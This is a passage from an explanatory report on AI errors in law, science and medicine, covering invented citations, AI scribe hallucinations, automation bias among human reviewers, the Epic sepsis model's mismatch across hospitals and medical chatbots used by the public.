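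Others accept that invented cases are declining but think subtler errors may be replacing them, as an article in Texas Lawyer suggested in November. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. These errors can look like ordinary legal writing, and a search will find the cited cases.

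The database can't settle this dispute, because its count would fall whether AI made fewer mistakes or the mistakes became harder to see. Charlotin records misquoted and misdescribed cases, but a judge has to notice them first, and a misdescribed case is harder to notice than one that doesn't exist. Charlotin's explanation is the better supported of the two because so far there are examples of subtle errors but no count of them over time, though the mixed results for ChatGPT's free models weaken it somewhat.

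### Invented references in science

Scientific papers are easier to audit than court filings because large public indexes list most of the literature. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues used such indexes to check the references in biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, and published the results in *The Lancet* in May. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes their method. An automated system used each reference's identifier to fetch the matching paper, then compared that paper's details with the reference. It filtered out likely false alarms and searched four databases for the remaining titles. If a title appeared in none of them, the team classed the reference as fabricated.

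In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 it was one in 458, and for papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277. Altogether, the team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In one paper on a surgical technique, 18 of 30 references were fake, each tailored to the topic and credited to real urologists.

Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the flagged papers remained uncorrected, so journals had dealt with only about 45 of them. HealthDay reports that other papers now cite some of the fake studies listed in the surgical paper. Fake references may eventually harm patients, since doctors who write treatment guidelines assume that the studies in a reference list exist.

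The audit's precision was 91%, so roughly one in eleven flagged references was a false alarm. The team did not measure how many fakes the system missed, and according to Practical Neurology, the audit excluded references without PubMed identifiers. The audit also could not determine what caused the rise in fake references. Paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, may account for some of it, but the sharpest increase came in mid-2024, about when papers written with the first popular chatbots would have been published.

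Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and tracked the share they could not find. Some titles were always unfindable because of typing errors or gaps in the indexes, so the team used the rate before chatbots as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before peer review, and 1.91% on SSRN, a similar server for social science and law. Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, they estimated 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025 in the four collections they studied.

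For published biomedical papers, Zhao's team put the excess at 27 per 10,000 references. Topaz's figures come to only one or two per 10,000, even in early 2026. Much of the gap probably comes from references without identifiers, since an invented paper has no identifier unless the model makes one up too. The excess could also include references that became harder to find for other reasons. Both teams found a steep rise from 2024, so the rise is much more certain than the exact rate.

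Zhao and colleagues found few papers full of fake references but many with one or two among real ones, which suggests that authors accepted a list from a chatbot and checked only part of it. An estimated 78.8% of the fake references in papers submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. Journal editors and reviewers also missed most of them. When the team followed 2,241 biology preprints into journals, 85.3% of the fake references were still in the published version. Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, now lists a growing number of papers that exist only as entries in other papers' reference lists, so someone who checks carelessly may conclude that a fake reference is real.

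### A government report, a football ban and a medical note

Courts and journals at least expect somebody to look up sources, but in other settings the person harmed may never see the document.

In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte delivered a report to the Australian government on the automated system that penalises people who miss their obligations while on unemployment benefits. The report cost about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. In October Deloitte issued a corrected version with the same recommendations, disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o system for part of the work and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. Other consultancies have had the same problem. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* (Hale, June 2026)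 covers a similar discovery in a report by KPMG.

In the English case, a safety committee in Birmingham decided in October 2025 to bar fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a football match against Aston Villa, after advice from West Midlands Police. The force's intelligence included an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told members of parliament that the error came from an ordinary web search. In January 2026 he admitted that Microsoft's assistant Copilot had produced it. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in him, and he retired soon afterwards. The police evidence had several other faults, so the ban can't be blamed on Copilot alone. But the fans lost their chance to attend partly because of evidence they had not seen and could not correct.

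In medicine, the false text goes into the patient's record. Koenecke and colleagues showed that speech-to-text models such as Whisper can add sentences that nobody spoke. Many newer products, known as AI scribes, transcribe the appointment and then use a language model to condense the transcript into a clinical note. This second step can introduce more false statements and also omit things that were said.

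Asgari and colleagues, several of whom worked for the scribe maker Tortus, tested this second step in a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. Doctors compared 12,999 sentences in AI-written notes with the transcripts behind them. They judged 1.47% of the sentences to be hallucinated, and 44% of those to be serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The models also left out 3.45% of the information in the transcripts. These averages cover many versions of the instructions to the model, including poor ones. The best versions produced fewer serious errors than earlier studies had found in notes written by doctors. A hospital can't infer its own scribe's error rate from the averages, so it should ask the vendor for a test of the exact version it is buying.

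To correct a false sentence, a doctor must remember the conversation or go back to the recording, which may be gone. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that Nabla, a company whose scribe was built on Whisper, deleted the audio to protect patients' data. Early deletion reduces the damage from a leak, as Together AI's stolen samples showed, but it also destroys the best evidence of what the patient said. A hospital could get most of the benefits of both keeping and deleting the audio by deleting it once the doctor has approved the note.

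### Checks before a document is filed

The simplest check is to look up whether a source exists. CourtListener, a free collection of American court decisions, has a tool that does this for case citations. Software developers can use it to check a whole brief at once against more than 18 million citations. The tool would have immediately exposed the fake cases in the Avianca brief. But Hicks, whose organisation runs CourtListener, warns that the tool does not check whether a case supports the point it is cited for.

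Liu and colleagues tested whether AI could do the rest. They took excerpts from briefs that lawyers had filed before 2022, planted errors in half of the excerpts, and added examples of case summaries by language models. They then gave several models access to legal databases and web search. The table shows how GPT-5 did in the study's first version, from May 2026.

| Error | What a checker needs | Share GPT-5 found |
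|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A list of real cases | 100% |
| The name and the reference number belong to different cases | A list of real cases | 97.1% |
| The page number is wrong | The official page numbers | 18.2% |
| The quotation is altered | The full decision | 82.6% |
| The case does not support the point | The full decision and a careful reading | 84.0% |

The poor result for page numbers has a mundane cause. Free databases often lack the official page numbers, which come from commercial publishers.

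False alarms are a bigger obstacle. In the June version of *Who Checks the Citations?*, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the planted errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained one. For Claude Code, an Anthropic agent running the Opus 4.8 model, 76.1% of flags were correct, but it found only 62.8% of the errors. About a quarter of the citations in the full test collection contained an error, far more than in a typical filing, so if a clerk used either checker on ordinary briefs, a larger share of its flags would probably be false alarms. A real brief can also contain hundreds of citations, whereas the test excerpts had a median of two. These checkers can help a careful reader decide where to look, but a court could not safely reject a filing based on a flag alone.

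Asking several models is an easier way to filter reference lists. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that, in a test of 69,557 citations from ten models, accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when at least three models gave the same citation. Models tend to agree on famous works, so this filter may reject real but obscure sources.

Courts have mostly responded with rules. In late May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that their authorities exist and that they have cited them accurately. Rabb (2026), in *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings*, linked the change to growing concern about AI. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that Connecticut's judges require lawyers and self-represented people to check AI output independently, and that those who don't may lose their case.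 In November the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit made human review mandatory for every filing that uses AI, which Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, calls unprecedented. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule but decided against it. Lawyers already had a duty to check what they sign, so a certificate mainly reminds them of it.

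Penalties vary widely. Vaquill found a dollar figure in only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. The median was $3,000 and the maximum was $110,204, and these sums include both fines and the other side's legal fees. Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 recent cases in *After the Hallucination* and concluded that the seriousness of the error sets the starting point for the penalty, but that delay, concealment and blaming others often make the outcome worse.

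It is less clear whether sanctions prevent further fake citations. The legal writer Bryan Garner argues that a lawyer who has personally paid a fine is unlikely to skip the check again. That is plausible for individual lawyers, but not always true. Masnick describes a case from June 2026 in which lawyers caught citing fake cases filed a corrected brief that contained more of them. The wider profession did not obviously learn from Avianca. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, observed that the problem persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. The number of American cases involving lawyers rose steeply for two years while courts kept imposing fines. AI use was also growing fast, so there might have been even more cases without the fines. The new rules cannot explain why the number began to fall in the second quarter of 2026, since Florida's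 came late in that quarter and the Tenth Circuit's came in November.

Sanctions are a particularly poor fit for people without lawyers, who account for most of the cases. Many do not know that a chatbot can invent a case, and they cannot afford the databases that would reveal it. Canadian courts can reasonably expect anyone to look up a case because CanLII, a free public database, covers every Canadian jurisdiction. Liu and colleagues suggest that American courts make their records free to the public too, and screen documents automatically at or before filing, so that people get a warning while a mistake is still easy to fix. Topaz's team wants journals to screen manuscripts automatically before peer review. A simple lookup can already catch most invented sources, but a person still has to read the original to catch a misdescribed case or an invented sentence in a medical note.

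## Why do people who check AI outputs miss the errors?

People who check AI outputs miss errors for three main reasons. The first is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. The second is anchoring, where people form their own judgement but stay too close to an answer they have already seen. The third is that checking takes time and overruling a machine can get a reviewer into trouble, so some people skip the check or ignore what they find.

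A doctor shows automation bias when she copies an AI's wrong diagnosis without thinking. She shows anchoring when she would have put a patient's risk at 20% but settles on 60% after seeing the AI's score of 80%. A doctor who knows the score is wrong but follows it to protect her licence shows neither bias, and a course in critical thinking will not help her.

Researchers first studied these problems in aviation. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". They used "abuse" for automating a task without considering how this affects the people who still have to work with the machine. They also noted that frequent false alarms can make people trust a machine too little, and that a badly designed job can cause mistakes that look like the operator's fault.

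### Experiments with wrong AI advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary references. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

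Doctors who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from missing out on good advice rather than being misled by bad advice.

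*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having physicians answer first. Their system, CORA, answers questions about skin disease and cites its sources. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions on their own, then saw CORA's answers, judged whether the sources supported them and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

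In 48 of these decisions, the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. Physicians who thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support CORA's answer, physicians kept their own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and some of the questions with convincing sources may simply have been harder. But the gap is large, and it is worrying because AI products offer citations to help people check their answers.

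Radiologists face a similar problem when software marks something on a scan. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with a commercial AI tool and once without, at least four weeks apart. On half of the scans, the tool had marked at least one healthy vessel as an aneurysm.

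The three least experienced radiologists rated these healthy vessels "certainly not an aneurysm" 19 times out of 30 without the AI, but only 7 times with it. They also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans with the AI, compared with 9 without it. The three most experienced gave that rating 19 times both with and without the AI. Across all nine readers, the tool also raised the share of aneurysms found from 88% to 97% and cut reading time by about a quarter.

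*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience gave less protection. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

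Experts may have done so much worse in one study than in the other because the tasks differed. A radiologist can inspect a marked vessel directly, while choosing a category on a scale leaves more room for anchoring on the AI's answer. But Kim and colleagues tested only three readers at each level of experience, so the difference could also be due to chance.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tried to separate the two biases among people reading pathology images. About 7% of the time, people made errors they probably would not have made without the AI, which the paper calls automation bias "in its purest form". It concluded that this was not the main bias at work. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, although there may have been too few to detect an increase. The errors did seem to be more severe under time pressure, because people in a hurry stayed closer to the AI's wrong output.

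Most of these experiments contain far more errors than a good product would produce. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI tool was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Pathologists adopted its wrong answer in 12 readings, or 0.2% of the total. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports no detectable difference between the notes of doctors in real clinics who used a chatbot and those of doctors who worked without it. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, but it doesn't show that they would have noticed a mistake.

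### Time, accountability and fear

Office workers often check AI text that nobody else will read closely before it goes out. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments on such tasks, with 1,370 people. In the first, participants played a marketing agency employee and approved or rejected four AI-written posts for a clothes shop. Two posts contradicted the information participants had been given. One said the shop never closed, and the other promised free shipping on every order. The researchers told some participants to check thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager, and told the rest that a basic check was enough.

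People who felt less accountable for checking reported more complacency, and more complacent people were more likely to approve the false posts. The same pattern appeared among 160 retail workers, whose AI-written summary of customer reviews included invented praise for the colours. In another experiment, the link between low accountability and complacency was strongest when the task was complicated and people had several other urgent jobs.

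These results are weaker than they first appear. Once the analysis accounted for complacency, low accountability had no significant direct effect on whether people approved the errors. Complacency was also self-reported, and the analysis used how accountable people felt, not which instructions they had received. The experiments make it plausible that a named person who must explain a decision will check more carefully, but an employer can't use them to estimate how many more errors that person will catch.

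Skipping a check can also be a sensible choice for the worker. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who weighs the effort of checking against what the employer rewards. Even without any bias, this worker may check less than the employer wants. Small differences in skill can also change behavior sharply in the model, so that one worker finds careful checking worthwhile while a slightly less skilled colleague hands the whole task to the AI.

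Doctors who use NarxCare, the tool that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse, have a stronger reason not to overrule it. If a doctor prescribes a painkiller despite a high score and the patient overdoses, the recorded score could count against the doctor. Doctors are much less likely to be investigated for refusing a prescription, even if the patient then spends months in pain. Hoffmann reports that fear of investigation led doctors to prescribe less overall, even to people with a legitimate need.

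A doctor in this position may know that the score is wrong. Two of the radiologists in Kim's study described a milder version of the same pressure, saying they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. The NarxCare evidence comes from reported cases, though, and doctors also had other reasons to prescribe fewer opioids, including closer attention from the authorities. Nobody has separated the effect of the score from those pressures.

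### The English-test case

The British visa case involved much larger numbers. Many applicants proved their English with a test run by the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American non-profit. In February 2014 a BBC programme exposed organised cheating, including the use of stand-ins to take the test. ETS then used voice recognition to search its recordings for voices that appeared on more than one test.

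According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019), the software flagged 58,464 of 66,471 tests, or 88%. Hoffmann writes that it flagged 97%, but that is the share of British results that ETS eventually classed as "invalid" or "questionable". Two trained listeners independently checked each flagged recording. ETS reported that they confirmed 58% of the flags and that there was at least some doubt about the other 42%.

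Of the results from tests taken in Britain, ETS declared 33,663 invalid, 22,476 questionable and only 2,222 valid. The Home Office revoked the visas of people with invalid results if it could confirm their identity. People with questionable results kept their visas but had to take a new test and attend an interview to extend them. By March 2019, at least 11,356 people with a flag on their record had left the country, 2,468 of them by forced removal. The Home Office may have acted against some of them for reasons unrelated to the test.

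Hoffmann thinks automation bias and anchoring probably influenced the listeners. That is possible, but they rejected 42% of the software's flags, so they were not simply accepting its output. A bigger problem was that rejecting a flag rarely cleared the candidate. A listener who disagreed with the software could prevent an "invalid" result, but ETS could still call the result "questionable" because, for example, many other results from the same test centre were invalid.

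The number of innocent people who lost their visas is still disputed. Flagged people won 3,714 first-level appeals and the Home Office won 5,563, but an appeal can succeed for reasons unrelated to cheating. In 2019, a group of MPs called the evidence "confused, misleading, incomplete and unsafe", according to *New decision departs from SM and Qadir*, an article from EIN, an immigration-law information service.

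The Upper Tribunal (2022), a senior immigration court, took the opposite view. The Home Office's *Educational Testing Service (ETS) casework instructions* quote its finding that the voice recognition was "clearly and overwhelmingly reliable" at identifying a repeated voice. The tribunal had evidence of undercover footage in which whole rooms of candidates stepped aside for stand-ins. Fraud on that scale makes a very high share of flags more plausible than it looks. An expert report for the Home Office estimated that about 350 accusations, fewer than 1%, were false.

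Other experts questioned whether ETS could reliably match each recording to the right candidate. If ETS filed a stand-in's recording under the wrong name, an innocent person could lose a visa even though the software had recognised the voice correctly. Two listeners could not catch that error because they were checking the voice, not whether the recording was filed under the right name.

### Can a better tool let more errors through?

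Reviewers may become less careful as a tool improves. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* suggests that people might stop checking altogether if AI is accurate often enough. A simple formula shows when this would cancel out the improvement:

errors that get through = N × e × (1 − c)

Here N is the number of drafts, e is the share that contain an error, and c is the share of those errors that reviewers catch. The following numbers are illustrative and assume at most one error per draft.

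| | Errors in 10,000 drafts | Share reviewers catch | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older tool, 2% error rate | 200 | 80% | 40 |
| Better tool, careful reviewers | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| Better tool, trusting reviewers | 50 | 10% | 45 |

The better tool makes a quarter as many errors, but reviewers who trust it let slightly more errors through in total. For this to happen, the share of errors they catch must fall from 80% to below 20%.

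There is evidence that people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Per thousand images, that is about 35 missed objects when they were common and 3 when they were rare. Reading a medical note is a different task, but this evidence suggests that a large fall in the AI's error rate would usually outweigh the reviewer's loss of vigilance.

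With the better tool, careful checking would also take more time for each error caught. Suppose each check takes five minutes and catches 80% of errors. A reviewer would spend about five hours on checks for each error caught with the older tool, and about 21 hours with the better one. A busy employer may reasonably decide to spend those hours on something else, but the patient or customer then bears the risk of the remaining errors.

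### Which remedies work?

Showing reviewers why an AI system gave an answer has helped them spot bad reasoning less than hoped. An explanation is useful only if it looks weaker when the answer is wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not solve the problem. In Chanda's study, sources that seemed to support the advice made people more willing to accept it when it was correct, but also much less likely to resist it when it was wrong.

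Training people to use AI does not reliably protect them from missing errors either. The doctors in Pakistan did worse with flawed advice even after their 20-hour course, although the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. Hoffmann cites research in which people who knew little about AI relied on it more, while people who knew a lot distrusted it so much that their decisions also became less accurate. Training should therefore teach people when a particular tool tends to fail, since a general warning can lead them to reject good advice.

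Better evidence supports making people decide before they see the output. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other designs that force people to think, such as making them wait for the AI's answer. The designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but people liked them less. Deciding first doesn't fully solve the problem. Chanda's physicians had all written down their own answer and still abandoned it in about a third of the cases where they were right and CORA was wrong. Deciding first also takes longer, which removes part of the reason for using AI.

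A warning about a specific answer may help more than a general reminder to be careful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and put deliberate errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

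This is the most promising result among these trials, but the benefit could be smaller in practice. The researchers had inserted the errors, and other models may detect such errors more easily than mistakes that all the models tend to make. A shared mistake could get a green light, which might make the physician even more confident in it. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

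Most claims about human review omit c, but an employer could measure it by planting errors. A hospital could add 100 known false sentences to draft notes and count how many the doctors remove. Airports already do something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. Waiting for natural errors would take much longer, because at an error rate of 0.5% the hospital would have to recheck about 20,000 notes to find 100. If it planted errors, the hospital would need to make sure that every false sentence was removed before the note entered the patient's record. No study cited here tests the method on AI text.

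Audits of many decisions at once can reveal patterns that no individual reviewer sees. Hoffmann argues that biases are hard to detect in a single decision and that nobody carried out such an audit in the ETS case. An auditor could have tested the software and the listeners on recordings whose speakers were already known, including recordings by honest candidates, and separately checked that names matched recordings. An audit is most useful before anyone loses a visa, but the Home Office started acting against people with invalid results in May 2014, almost two years before it commissioned the expert estimate of false accusations.

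These measures would do little to help a doctor who fears punishment for overruling NarxCare. That doctor needs a way to record a reason for departing from the score and some assurance that a reasonable departure won't be treated as evidence of wrongdoing. This is an inference from the doctor's incentives, not a trial result.

### Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that requiring it can make matters worse by legitimising flawed tools. An agency can answer criticism by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

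*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that when reviewers have more to check than they can handle, the institution keeps approving things at the usual speed and appears normal from outside. Reviewers may approve whole batches without examining them closely, or judge an application by the applicant's reputation instead of its content.

Green wants an agency to show that a tool is suitable for the decision, and that people can actually oversee it, before the public has a say on whether to adopt it. He does not conclude that machines should decide alone.

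In most studies, people working with AI do better than people alone, but not necessarily better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first or the second opinion, yet the doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Kim's results suggest that people and AI can do better together than either does alone, since the radiologists found more aneurysms with the tool than without it and dismissed many of its false alarms. But Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen scans with false alarms, which gave the radiologists an unusual number of chances to improve on the tool.

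Chanda's published counts imply that CORA alone was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, compared with 82.6% for physicians who used it. In 94% of the decisions, at least one of them was right, so a physician who always knew which to trust would have done better than both. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) similarly found that, on average across 106 experiments, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better when the people were more accurate than the AI to begin with.

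These results suggest that human review is not always useless, but they support Green's demand for evidence. Review is most useful when the person has information the system lacks, has time to use it and can overrule the system without being punished. The radiologists had the scan and could dismiss a mark. The ETS listeners had only a recording, and even when they doubted the software, the candidate often remained under suspicion.

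## How can a system that works as designed be wrong for its setting?

Integration harm, where a system works as designed but does not suit its setting, can arise in three ways. The people or data may differ from those in the developer's tests. Someone may let the output settle a decision that it should only inform. Or the system may change how staff work, for example by taking up time they used to spend on something else.

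Researchers had names for these problems before chatbots became popular. In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) define "deployment bias" as a mismatch between the problem a model is supposed to solve and the way people use it. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) described five "traps" that designers can fall into when they ignore the social setting of their software. One is the "portability trap", which is assuming that a system designed for one setting will work in another. Another is the "ripple effect trap", which is overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour of the people and organisations around it.

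### How a change of setting makes alarms less reliable

The positive predictive value (PPV) of a test is the share of its alarms that are correct. It depends partly on how common the condition is among the people tested:

PPV = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Here s is the sensitivity, the share of ill people who set off an alarm; f is the false alarm rate, the share of healthy people who set one off; and p is the share of people who are ill. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two places take a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%.

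| | One person in five is ill | One person in fifty is ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 160 | 16 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| PPV | 67% | 14% |

The test is equally good at telling ill people from healthy ones in a specialist clinic and in a family doctor's practice. But a developer who tried it in the clinic could truthfully report that two in three alarms were correct, while a family doctor who bought it would find that only one in seven was correct. The doctor might then start ignoring the alarms, including the correct ones.

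### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records at many American hospitals, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. When a score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen, staff get an alert and decide what to do.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of this model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. About 7% of the patients developed sepsis. The model raised an alarm in 18% of stays but caught only a third of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alarms were correct. Its AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not, was 0.63. Guessing would give 0.5, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

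The sepsis prediction model's performance varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports values from outside tests ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Every hospital got the same formula, with a fixed weight for each piece of patient data. The formula also counted antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis, so an alarm could come after a doctor had already suspected an infection.

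In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. They set the threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

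| Health system | Patients with sepsis | False alarm rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 4% | 20% |

The new version was better at all four, but about three-quarters or more of its alarms were still false, compared with 86% to 93% of the old version's alarms on the same patients.

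The table also shows that a hospital can't predict its own PPV just by adjusting a published figure for its sepsis rate. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, which by itself should have made MetroHealth's alarms less reliable, but they were more reliable because the false alarm rate was much lower. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model does worse at specialist centres, where patients have more complicated illnesses and more of them develop sepsis after admission. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also differed. It was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so Michigan would have missed many more cases with Emory's threshold.

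As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. The 2026 study did not test whether either version saves lives. Even the old model may have helped in the right setting. In a randomised trial in MetroHealth's emergency department, published in 2022, Tarabichi and colleagues sent its alerts to doctors and pharmacists. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others.

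### Medical chatbots and the public

A chatbot that does well on medical exams may do much worse with patients, because an exam question already contains the important facts. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised Oxford study that tested this with 1,298 people in Britain. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Each participant imagined being the patient, named possible conditions and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

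When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using chatbots (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). People with a chatbot did no better or worse than the control group at choosing what to do next, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

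Information got lost in both directions. In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because people left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information, though in seven of those the person added more symptoms later. People also often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and people's final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 39%.

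Small differences in wording could also change the advice. The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reproduces replies to two people who described similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain. GPT-4o suggested that one rest in a dark room and take a painkiller. It told the other, who had written that the headache came on suddenly and was the worst ever, to go to the emergency room.

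Doctors are trained to ask for details that patients leave out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an old study by Hampton and colleagues of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis that doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one they finally accepted. A chatbot that relies on the user to volunteer the right facts skips much of this history-taking.

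Poor communication was only part of the problem. Even with the full scenario, the models chose the right course of action just 56.3% of the time. The participants were not ill, so people with real symptoms might describe them better, or worse if they were frightened.

Bean's team collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models are now several generations old. One of the study's authors, a family doctor, writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain, but the article does not name any. Three studies from 2026 are relevant, although none of them repeats the Oxford experiment:

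- *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested a product that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using cases written by doctors. It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice was much more likely to change if a friend or relative in the story played down the symptoms. No members of the public took part.
- *MedRoundsQA* (2026) gave 60 difficult cases to trainee doctors and language models, who had to question the same simulated patient. The doctors made the correct diagnosis 48% of the time and the models 27%, and the doctors needed 40% fewer turns.
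- *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a symptom chatbot, to test whether follow-up questions make its diagnoses more accurate. This is the closest to the Oxford study because real people described their symptoms. But it measured the accuracy of the chatbot's list of diagnoses, and every group used a chatbot, so it can't show whether people make better decisions with one.

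The simulated patients in *MedRoundsQA* are a weak substitute for real ones. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models, the simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated users and real people also did well in different scenarios. It is therefore still unclear how much the newest chatbots help the public. They may ask better questions, but exam scores don't measure that.

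### Face matches and risk scores

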